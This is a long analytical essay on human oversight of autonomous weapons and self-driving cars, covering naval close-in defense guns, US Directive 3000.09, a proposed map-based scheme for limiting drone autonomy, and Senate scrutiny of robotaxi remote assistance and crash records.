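The destroyer USS Gravely had an even smaller margin in the Red Sea in January 2024, when its Phalanx gun shot down a Houthi missile about a mile away. One type of Houthi cruise missile flies at about 1,100 km/h, according to Tollast (2024) in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, and would cover a mile in about five seconds. Earlier missiles had been stopped at eight miles or more, according to a CNN report quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A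 defense official declined to explain why the ship had relied on the Phalanx, its last line of defense, Military Times reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

At that speed, the Phalanx sequence described by NavWeaps would leave about 18 seconds between the radar's lock and the first shell. At 700 m/s, it would leave 8. A supervisor who has tracked the object from 10 miles out might use those seconds well, but one who looks up only when the radar locks on probably could not.

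Some weapons act too fast for a person to intervene, however well prepared. Tanks carry *active protection systems*, which shoot down anti-tank rockets just before they hit. In another illustrative case, a rocket fired from 200 meters away at 250 m/s would arrive in 0.8 seconds, so the crew can decide only whether to switch the system on.

### Whether an unusable veto is control

Critics argue that a veto nobody has time to use gives no control, and that it may do harm by making a machine's decision look like a person's. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that an operator without time to think will rubber-stamp the machine's decisions, and it proposes a minimum decision time. The group also points out that a weapon's design largely determines the conditions for oversight before the weapon reaches its users. Having people at the controls did not prevent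 the US warship Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, or Patriot batteries from shooting down allied aircraft in 2003.

The objection is correct about the single shot, but designers might still be able to give the person more time, reduce the damage from a missed veto, or give the person something else to decide.

Slowing the engagement works for some threats. A crew can warn a patrol boat, and a weapon can wait before firing at a slow drone. Against a fast missile, a crew that holds its fire loses the chance to launch a second interceptor if the first one misses. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt time-critical defense from its minimum, so its proposal would not constrain Phalanx and would mainly affect weapons with more time to respond.

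Detecting threats from farther away is the most effective way to give a person more time to decide, where it is available. A ship's radar 20 meters above the water cannot detect a missile flying 5 meters above the waves until it is about 28 km away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. A radar aircraft at 3,000 meters could in principle detect the same missile more than 200 km away. This helps even if the interceptor's range stays the same, because the crew can judge the object before it comes within reach. Israel's Arrow system, which intercepts long-range ballistic missiles, benefits from early detection. A missile from Yemen or Iran takes about 10 minutes to arrive, and an officer presses the launch button, according to Daily Alert's *The IDF Soldiers Operating the Arrow Air Defense System*. But most of those minutes are spent detecting the missile and working out where it is heading,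 which may still leave only seconds for the launch decision.

**Limiting the mode to unmanned targets** makes mistakes less harmful. If the machine fires only at missiles, shells and drones, a wrong shot wastes ammunition but kills nobody aboard the target. US policy partly does this. The 2023 directive, whose text appears in Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, exempts supervised weapons from its extra senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment, not people. But "equipment" includes piloted aircraft, and a weapon can hit something it was not aiming at. In 1991 a Phalanx on the USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of radar decoys released by the battleship Missouri. Four rounds struck the Missouri, about three miles away, without injuring anyone.

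**Letting the person change modes** means the captain judges whether an attack is likely, whether friendly aircraft are near, and how much freedom the software should have for the next hour, rather than judging each shot. There is usually time to answer those questions. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* describes a similar arrangement in 2026, in which software largely chooses which of Israel's defenses will engage a missile, under a policy that the air force sets with its interceptor stocks in mind.

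Of these replies, the last fits actual practice best, but accepting it means conceding the most to the critics. A captain who turns on Auto-Special and cannot review the shots has authorized them in advance, though being able to turn the system off is still useful. Captains can also choose badly. In 1987 the USS Stark's Phalanx was on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. Tighter human control can fail too. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down a US Navy jet while the gun was in manual mode, after an officer gave the order to fire too early. Both crew members ejected safely.

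The same practice counts against making supervision the normal setting. The Aegis captain whom Scharre interviewed was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic rules active, because his crew could fire manually within seconds and activate the rules with a button. He wanted a person in the loop "as much as possible", and kept Auto-Special for attacks that would overwhelm his watch of ten or twelve people. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, similarly prefer "management by consent" to "management by exception", because having to agree keeps an operator engaged. They would relax that requirement only when the time available approaches zero. A last-ditch gun may have almost no time whenever it is needed, which is why SIPRI assumes such guns normally run under supervision alone.

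### Why attack is different

Phalanx can use crude rules to recognize an incoming missile because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at several hundred meters per second. A truck parked under trees can't be recognized by its motion, so software must rely on its shape, heat or radio signals. SIPRI found that false detections rose significantly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Newer software does better, but even identifying the truck perfectly would not show who is standing behind it.

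Defensive and attacking weapons also operate in different surroundings. A ship's crew defends a small area that it can watch continuously and where it can test its rules with the weapons switched off. An attacking weapon goes somewhere its supervisor may never have seen and where civilians may be living, and the supervisor can veto its actions only by radio. Even defensive weapons are used differently on land. Phalanx at sea can also engage fast boats, while its land version, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes this difference to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. Centurion's shells also self-destruct in the air so that they do not land live on the people below.

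An attacking drone can usually wait if its operator doesn't respond. When the target is a depot or a parked radar, for example, it can circle or go home. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* applies the military's existing levels of permission in this way, allowing autonomous fire at missiles too fast for people to react to but requiring a person to authorize each engagement in a dense city such as Tehran.

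Some attacks cannot wait, because a target such as a mobile missile launcher may fire and drive off within minutes. Destroying the launcher before it fires also protects the people it was aimed at, so the distinction between attack and defense is not always clear. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed a weapon for this purpose, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. It could fly about 70 miles, search 62 square miles and strike anything that matched its library of targets. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, writes in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that a data link would have allowed supervision but added cost and a new weak point.

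Work nevertheless opposes requiring a live veto for every weapon. His example is a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. He warns that requiring a veto could push commanders back to unguided bombs, which do more damage to whatever is nearby. The example is a good argument against demanding a veto at every step, but it depends on someone having picked out the group of vehicles before the release. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, goes further and urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, and to define the human judgment it expects throughout the engagement.

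## The view that people should set the limits before launch and then let the machine act

In Work's example of the bomb dispenser, the only real decision people make is whether to release 40 munitions over that group of vehicles at that moment. Some lawyers, officers and former officials think most autonomous weapons should rely on prior authorization in this way. The commander takes responsibility for the launch, and after that nobody has to approve the weapon's shots or even watch them.

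### A decision older than AI

Navies have relied on decisions made before launch for more than a century. In 1943 German submarines began firing torpedoes that steered toward the noise of a ship's propellers. The torpedo ran straight for a few hundred meters and then turned toward the sound, whether it came from an enemy ship or a friendly one, so crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after a shot. They also had to fire only where an enemy ship was the loudest thing in the water.

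Laying a minefield takes more foresight, because a mine may sit in the water for months before a ship comes near. At The Hague in 1907, governments agreed that a drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it, and that a torpedo must become harmless once it had missed. Land mines show why an authorization needs an end date, because many have killed farmers decades after the fighting they were laid for.

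The laws of war require certain judgments before an attack. In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that a person can make them while programming the weapon and deciding to use it in particular surroundings. On their view, an autonomous weapon is therefore not unlawful in itself, but launching one where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians would be unlawful, as it would be with any other weapon.

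Horowitz extends his argument about the image-recognition missile to a future version of the Air Force's drone wingmen, which a commander would send to find enemy bombers and fire on them without further human approval. Trials would first have to show that the software recognizes bombers accurately. Horowitz is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which he expects to need close oversight and a narrow mission because it would encounter a far greater variety of objects and situations. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomous weapons easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is.

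The Australian researcher Kate Devitt calls her version of this view *meaningful human command*. In a 2023 chapter of that name, she proposes an "advance control directive", modeled on the document in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer answer. A commander would decide beforehand what a weapon may do in situations that will unfold too fast, or too slowly, for anyone to supervise. One weakness is that only software is present to detect a situation the commander never imagined, whereas a doctor reading a patient's document at the bedside may notice that the patient never imagined this illness.

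Some who accept the legal argument still want commanders to be able to intervene after launch. Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, set out the view that the law requires competent and reasonable analysis but does not require a human to do it. They expect armies to field fully autonomous weapons, but argue that commanders need a way to override such a weapon, or at least turn it off, and that a commander without one cannot be held responsible if the weapon goes astray. If they are right about responsibility, a weapon that nobody can recall undermines the promise that the person who launched it will answer for it.

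### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy is closer to this view than to one that requires an operator to approve, or be able to veto, each attack in real time. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended must stop or get further input from an operator.

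Most autonomous weapons also need two approvals from senior officials. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, including the risk to people and things that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, a similar panel checks the results:

- Trials have shown that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment.
- Training explains its limits to operators and commanders.
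- Engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.
- Somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.
- Lawyers have completed their review.

A substantial change in the algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures sends the weapon back through both reviews.

The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed vehicles. It also exempts some non-lethal weapons used against equipment, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. It does not cover mines. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

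The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the operator selected, much as in the Geneva text. A particular formation of tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of radar does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) considers a drone swarm launched at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier and that has since scattered. At 30 km/h, a tank could be 10 km away. If the swarm looks for individual tanks, it may no longer be attacking what the commander selected, and the directive does not settle whether it may continue.

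The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not restrict research, experiments or prototypes. It also does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz, whose office rewrote it, explains that the drafters left those words out on purpose. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". The directive's text supports Horowitz. The official may have meant only that somebody always authorizes the use of force, as somebody does when laying a minefield.

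Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress can learn more, because the Pentagon must send it a report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### New doctrine and an overdue revision

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on targeting, which is how American forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

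With monitoring, a person would still be on the loop. With complete autonomy, human control would be limited to what people had decided beforehand. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for this case but doesn't supply any. The Pentagon responded to Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be accurate, since the chapter is about future weapons and the response was about present ones.

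President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to update the policy itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for revising Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to June 5, so the deadline was September 3. No revised directive could be found in public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days, so they could learn of a revision before the public does.

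The memorandum may make the revision harder to write. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for military AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, that definition would seem to exclude a missile that nobody can contact after launch, though the Pentagon could argue that corrective action includes reprogramming the next missile.

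The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to use such weapons. A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Carey's map

The directive requires weapons to stay within limits on time and area but gives commanders no method for choosing them. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposed one in August 2026 in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. He thinks approval of each attack can no longer be the main safeguard, because war now seldom allows the communication link, time and attention it needs. He writes that hasty approval often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

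Carey would have people decide things they have time to think about. One is the drone's program, meaning the classes of target it may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do alone. Aegis crews already choose among programs in this sense. But a single flight may cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty field. A program cautious enough for the village wastes most of the drone's usefulness over the field, and changing the program in flight requires a link. So Carey ties the program to a map:

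1. Testers give each type of drone a certified rating for each program, expressing how confident they are that it will carry the program out correctly.
2. The commander's staff divide the area into cells and classify the risk in each, based on where civilians and friendly forces are.
3. The commander sets a ceiling on autonomy for each cell. A drone with a high enough rating may choose targets there by itself, while a lower-rated one needs direct human control.
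4. The commander opens the cell for a limited time.
5. The drone carries the map and a clock, and switches programs when it crosses a line or reaches a set time. If a window expires, it drops to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads new instructions.

Armies already use parts of this approach. A "kill box" is a block of the map that commanders open and close at set times, and a no-fire area is a place they put off limits. Carey would also vary how much the machine may decide. His rules would allow an autonomous attack in a cell containing a hospital if the drone's rating were high enough, which few supporters of a treaty would accept. He also wants every boundary to record who set it and when, and when it expires, so that investigators could check whether someone had classified the cell wrongly or certified the drone too generously.

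### One flight, with drift

Suppose a drone takes off at 14:00 and flies straight at 100 km/h. Jamming blocks its radio and satellite navigation throughout the flight. Its rating allows it to attack armored vehicles by itself on open ground. The commander has loaded three cells, and the most restrictive mode applies everywhere else. The figures are illustrative.

| Distance from launch | What is there | Ceiling | Margin at the far edge |
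|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 km | Inhabited village | A person must approve each attack | 50 m |
| 7 to 8 km | Friendly platoon | No attacks | 80 m |
| 10 to 14 km | Empty enemy ground | Drone may attack armored vehicles from 14:05 to 14:25 | 140 m |

Over the village, the drone's software identifies an armored vehicle in the square. Jamming prevents anyone from approving an attack, so the drone flies on. Three kilometers later it mistakes one of the platoon's own vehicles for an enemy one, and the map prevents the attack. At 14:06 it reaches the empty ground and may now strike any armored vehicle it finds. At 14:25 it must stop, even if a tank is in view.

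All this works only if the drone can determine its position accurately. Without satellite signals, it estimates its position from its own sensors, and the error grows. Carey would not certify a drone for a cell if its position is too uncertain, but he gives no limit for that uncertainty. The margins in the table assume an error of 1 percent of the distance flown, or 100 meters after 10 km.

When the drone calculates that it has reached the empty ground, it may still be 100 meters short. It must therefore wait until its own estimate reads about 10.1 km, and stop attacking at about 13.9 km. It needs similar strips along the sides, because it can also drift sideways. A cell 4 km across loses little this way, but small cells shrink fast:

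| Distance flown | Margin on every side | Usable part of a 1 km square | Usable part of a 500 m square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 100 m | 64% | 36% |
| 20 km | 200 m | 36% | 4% |
| 40 km | 400 m | 4% | None |

Carey observes that the right program can change "block by block". A city block 150 meters wide would have no usable interior after 7.5 km of jammed flight.

Searching makes the error worse because the error grows with the distance flown rather than the distance from the launch point. Circling over the empty ground until 14:25 would add about 32 km to the drone's flight and increase the margin from 100 meters to about 420. If the ground is a square 4 km on each side, the usable part falls from 90 percent to 62 percent. If 1 percent is the typical error rather than the largest, a careful commander would double or triple every margin.

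A drone can reduce the error by matching its camera's view with stored images of the terrain, but this is harder in darkness, smoke or snow, or where shelling has flattened the landmarks. So the map is most dependable for large cells and short flights, and least dependable in towns, where the differences between one street and the next matter most.

### When civilians enter an open cell

A map shows where people were when someone last looked. Suppose a surveillance aircraft found the cell empty at 13:50. By 14:25 a person on foot at 5 km/h could have walked almost 3 km, past the middle of the cell, and a family fleeing by car could be anywhere in it. The staff might see them and close the cell, but a drone whose radio is jammed would not receive the new map.

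Carey concedes that keeping the classifications right as the battle moves is "the real work". A commander can shorten the window, keep watching until launch, or use a drone that breaks off when its camera detects people. Limits on the type of target also help when the limits on area and time fail. If the drone may attack only armored vehicles, a person on foot is in danger mainly when near one or when the software makes a mistake.

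An attack in 2024 shows the risk of limiting a weapon mainly by area. A swarm of ten autonomous drones came down on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The drones' maker said of using them on a selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, a medic or a surrendering soldier in the field would have been in as much danger as anyone else.

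Supporters can point out that few civilians remain near the front in Ukraine, where drones have made movement close to suicidal across a belt 15 to 25 km deep. Classifying the risk to civilians there as low may often be correct, but it would still endanger people who have to cross the belt to escape, and their movements are hard to predict from a map.

Commanders can also choose a bad location from the start. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators directed a drone to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Its software then selected a target there, probably the propane tanks, and three civilians died. Civilians obviously use gas stations, so an honest risk classification would have ruled out an autonomous attack there, even without new surveillance. But no system of cells can restrain a commander who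 is willing to hit such a place.

### What "appropriate" allows

Critics of the American policy complain that "appropriate levels of human judgment" could mean anything. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Britain uses a similar phrase, "appropriate human oversight", and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A Senate defense bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS found that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

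Defenders reply that any fixed level would be too strict for a ship's gun or too loose for a tank in a town. The laws of war also depend on flexible words, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. This is a good reason for the policy to include a flexible word somewhere, but courts and public inquiries have argued over "excessive" in the open for decades, while the Pentagon decides what is "appropriate" in reviews that it will not discuss. Carey's records would let an investigator compare a cell's classification with what the staff knew when they drew the cell, but they would help the public only if somebody outside the chain of command could read them.

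### Whether a rating holds in a new place

A certified rating summarizes how a drone performed in trials, but the same performance can be acceptable in one place and disastrous in another. Suppose a drone recognizes 95 percent of enemy radars and mistakes one harmless truck in 1,000 for a radar. On a plateau with one radar and ten trucks, about 1 percent of its identifications will be wrong. At the edge of a town with one radar and 2,000 trucks, about two-thirds will be wrong, even though the software's error rates for radars and trucks are unchanged.

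This example supports Carey's idea of pairing ratings with places, since testers could certify the drone for the plateau but not for the town. The pairing helps less against tricks an enemy adopts after the trials, such as new paint or decoys. Carey accepts that certification will never be perfect. Directive 3000.09 addresses the problem by requiring monitoring after a weapon enters service and retesting when changes call for it.

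It is uncertain whether programs will do the monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its AI guidelines had filled only three of ten authorized posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey is evidence of thin planning but does not show that any ratings have already failed.

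A stricter rule would make ratings expire, as the windows on Carey's map do. A drone would need human approval again when the enemy changed its camouflage, or after a fixed number of weeks, until testers renewed its rating. If the radio was jammed during that time, the drone could not attack. Commanders would lose the use of their drones just as the enemy was adapting, and would have strong reason to ask for a waiver.

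## The competing views on who should watch over self-driving vehicles

Driverless taxis already operate under a form of prior authorization. A company decides which streets, speeds and weather its software can handle, and the car carries passengers within those limits without anyone approving each turn. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered 271 million miles this way by the end of June 2026.

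People disagree about how much live supervision the car needs beyond those limits. Some city politicians and unions want a licensed person in the car, watching the road throughout. Senator Edward Markey and others would accept an empty driver's seat only if qualified people elsewhere can reach the car and guide it promptly. Waymo and most of its competitors say the software must drive safely without outside help, and remote staff should only advise it.

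Supervising a car differs from supervising a weapon because stopping is usually safe. A car that cannot handle a situation can normally slow down, pull over and wait, but a naval gun under missile attack cannot wait. Taxis are also not meant to hurt people, so nobody has to weigh deaths against military advantage. A taxi company has to keep injuries rare, and outsiders can use crash reports and mileage to check whether it does.

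Stopping still causes harm in some places. Waymo cars have delayed emergency crews and worsened large traffic jams, according to *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026), and they blocked streets in San Francisco when a blackout put out the traffic lights. A car that stops across a fire station's entrance has reached a stable stopped state, but it keeps the fire engine from leaving.

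### A licensed person in the car

Tesla requires owners to supervise its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system. The system is Level 2, so the owner remains the driver and must watch the road constantly. In the terms used for weapons, the owner is "on the loop" and can override the system by steering or braking.

In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed a similar rule for robotaxis. Each car would carry a licensed "safety monitor," paid at least the minimum wage, with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that no other American city had proposed such a rule. The council passed it by 7 votes to 6 on October 1. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day, and on October 15 its supporters fell short of the nine votes needed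 to override him, FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* reported.

A human monitor in the driver's seat needs no radio link, sees the whole street, and can move the car at once when a firefighter signals. Unions representing rideshare drivers argue that driverless cars cannot cope with severe weather, road hazards and disrupted traffic, the conditions in which a monitor would be most useful.

Waymo called the ordinance a "de facto ban" because a robotaxi that must carry a paid driver saves little money compared with an ordinary taxi. Frey also called it a back-door ban and emphasized how driverless cars could help people with disabilities, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

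Jobs matter at least as much as safety in disputes over who should watch self-driving cars. Washington, D.C., allows companies to test the cars only with a safety driver at the wheel, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. A bill to let them operate without one failed on a 3–3 committee vote in November 2026. One member who voted no said he supported bringing the cars to the city but worried about existing jobs, Ibrahim reports in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*. Protecting drivers' livelihoods is a legitimate aim for a council, but crash statistics can't show whether requiring a monitor in every car is the right way to do it.

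Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that owners of supervised cars carry the legal and moral responsibility for software whose workings they cannot see and which they were never trained to oversee. They also cite interviews with 26 professional safety drivers, who had learned to brake, steer or take over early because they expected certain mistakes from the software. These habits prevent crashes but can hide the software's faults from engineers and regulators.

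### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's cars have nobody in the driver's seat, but they can contact a remote assistant. In Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, the example is a construction zone where cones narrow two lanes into one. Some cones are out of line and others have fallen over, so it is unclear which lane is closed. The exchange runs roughly like this:

1. The software detects that it has low confidence about which lane is open. The car slows down, and moves to the side of the lane if it can.
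2. It sends its camera and sensor data to an assistant with a question. A Waymo spokesperson said that the questions are generally multiple-choice, according to Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026).
3. The assistant studies the scene and answers that the right lane is closed and the left one is open.
4. The software compares this answer with what its sensors detect. It checks whether the left lane is visible and whether anything is standing in it.
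5. If the answer fits, the car drives through. If it doesn't, the software can ask again, or refuse the advice and keep the car where it is.

Waymo told Markey that its remote workers answer a car's request in seconds on average, and that the car keeps working on the problem while it waits and usually solves it alone, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A separate American team handles crashes and other incidents. Its members can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at about 3 km/h, but as of February they had done so only in training.

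The assistants do not watch the cars between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that they respond only when the software contacts them. This keeps staffing low, with about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars at the time, and spares them hours of watching uneventful video. But they can help only when the software detects its own uncertainty. If it makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty, it will not send a request, and no assistant will be watching.

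Tesla gives the remote staff of its robotaxis more power. As a last resort, an operator may take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to TechSpot's account of the company's letter to Markey. Operators may do this only to get a stuck car out of the way. The speed cap limits the damage a video delay can cause, since a car at 10 mph travels only about 1.3 meters in three-tenths of a second. Miller writes that the Chinese robotaxi companies Baidu and WeRide also use staff who can drive the cars remotely.

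Tesla's design lets a remote operator drive a car whose software is stuck. However, anyone who breaks into the system could also drive the car, and the operator sees the street through a camera and a mobile network. Waymo avoids both problems by leaving all the driving to the software, but it sometimes has to send someone to retrieve a car.

### What Markey asked, and what the companies answered

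Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants rules for these remote workers. In letters to the companies, he compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who need a federal license and share responsibility for a flight with its captain (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He argued that the assistants should work in the United States and criticized the lack of rules requiring them to hold a driver's license or stay sober on duty. Only Florida requires them to be in the country, and no federal standard limits the delay before a car's pictures reach them.

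Emergency services say they need to be able to move a driverless car that is in their way. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars interfering with its work. A 2024 bill by California state senator Dave Cortese would have let cities regulate robotaxis and require an override that emergency crews could use, but it did not become law. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill to set national standards for keeping the cars out of emergency operations, with the support of San Francisco's leaders, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Waiting for the car to request help is a poor solution, because its software may not detect that it is blocking anyone.

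In February 2026 Markey sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The results appear in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*:

- All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.
- Only Waymo used staff abroad. About half of its assistants worked in the Philippines, with local driver's licenses instead of American ones.
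- Average delays on the link varied widely between companies, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for theirs.
- Several companies explained that a car that cannot reach its assistants in time will usually pull off the road and wait.
- Every company assured him that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

The refusal to give intervention rates is the most damaging result. Markey had asked for the number of assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share in which a person's answer changed the car's planned action. With those two numbers, anyone could estimate how much of the driving depends on people. A car that requests help once a month and rarely changes its plan as a result depends on people much less than one that requests help on every trip and follows the answer.

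The little public information available does not establish how often self-driving cars receive remote help. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo remote operator who told Reuters in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. His office called the discrepancy unexplained. One likely explanation is that California's disengagement count covers cases in which the self-driving mode is switched off, and a remote assistant can help a car while that mode stays on. If so, both figures could be accurate, and the disengagement count would reveal almost nothing about remote help.

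Companies may have commercial reasons to keep secret how often their cars request remote help. The count alone can also mislead, because a cautious car might send many requests about trivial things and be safer for it. That is a reason to publish the count together with the share of answers that changed the car's plan. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for remote staff's locations and qualifications and for message delays, and require companies to report on their remote operations.

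### Whether advice is control

The industry replies that remote assistants advise the car but don't drive it. At a Senate hearing in February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Markey that the assistants' guidance was "just one additional input" and that the car always remained in charge of the driving. Miller compares the practice to a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher, which nobody takes as a sign that the driver can't drive. Miller also argues that a car that detects the limits of its software is better than one that guesses or freezes.

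Miller also likens the assistants to air traffic controllers, which supports Markey's position more than Waymo's. Controllers never touch an aircraft's controls, but pilots must normally follow their instructions, and governments license controllers for that reason. Waymo rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow each flight from start to finish. The distinction is fair, but it also means that Waymo's staff know less about a car's situation when they receive a question.

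A remote assistant's control over a self-driving car depends on how much of the assistant's advice the software can check. If the assistant says the left lane is open when a concrete barrier blocks it, the sensors detect the barrier and the software rejects the advice. If the assistant makes the same mistake about an empty lane that is closed because oncoming traffic will use it in a minute, the sensors detect nothing wrong. The software requested help only because it could not interpret the cones, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer, and the assistant in effect decides where the car goes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

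The companies are therefore right that their staff do not steer, but the line between driving a car and giving it specific directions "can be difficult to discern", as Markey's office rightly says. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, sidesteps this dispute over wording in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026). He argues that the question is whether the car and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together.

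### What the crash record measures

The most recent figures come from Waymo itself and cover 271 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a rate 82 percent lower. The rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95 percent lower. Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for anyone to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

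The improvement varies considerably by crash type. The expected numbers below are for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
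| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo counted its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that companies must file with federal regulators. For human drivers, it used police reports from the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to account for the roughly one third of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so others can repeat the calculation.

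The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, published a more independent check in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of every reported crash from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22 percent of the crashes on public roads met that standard, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

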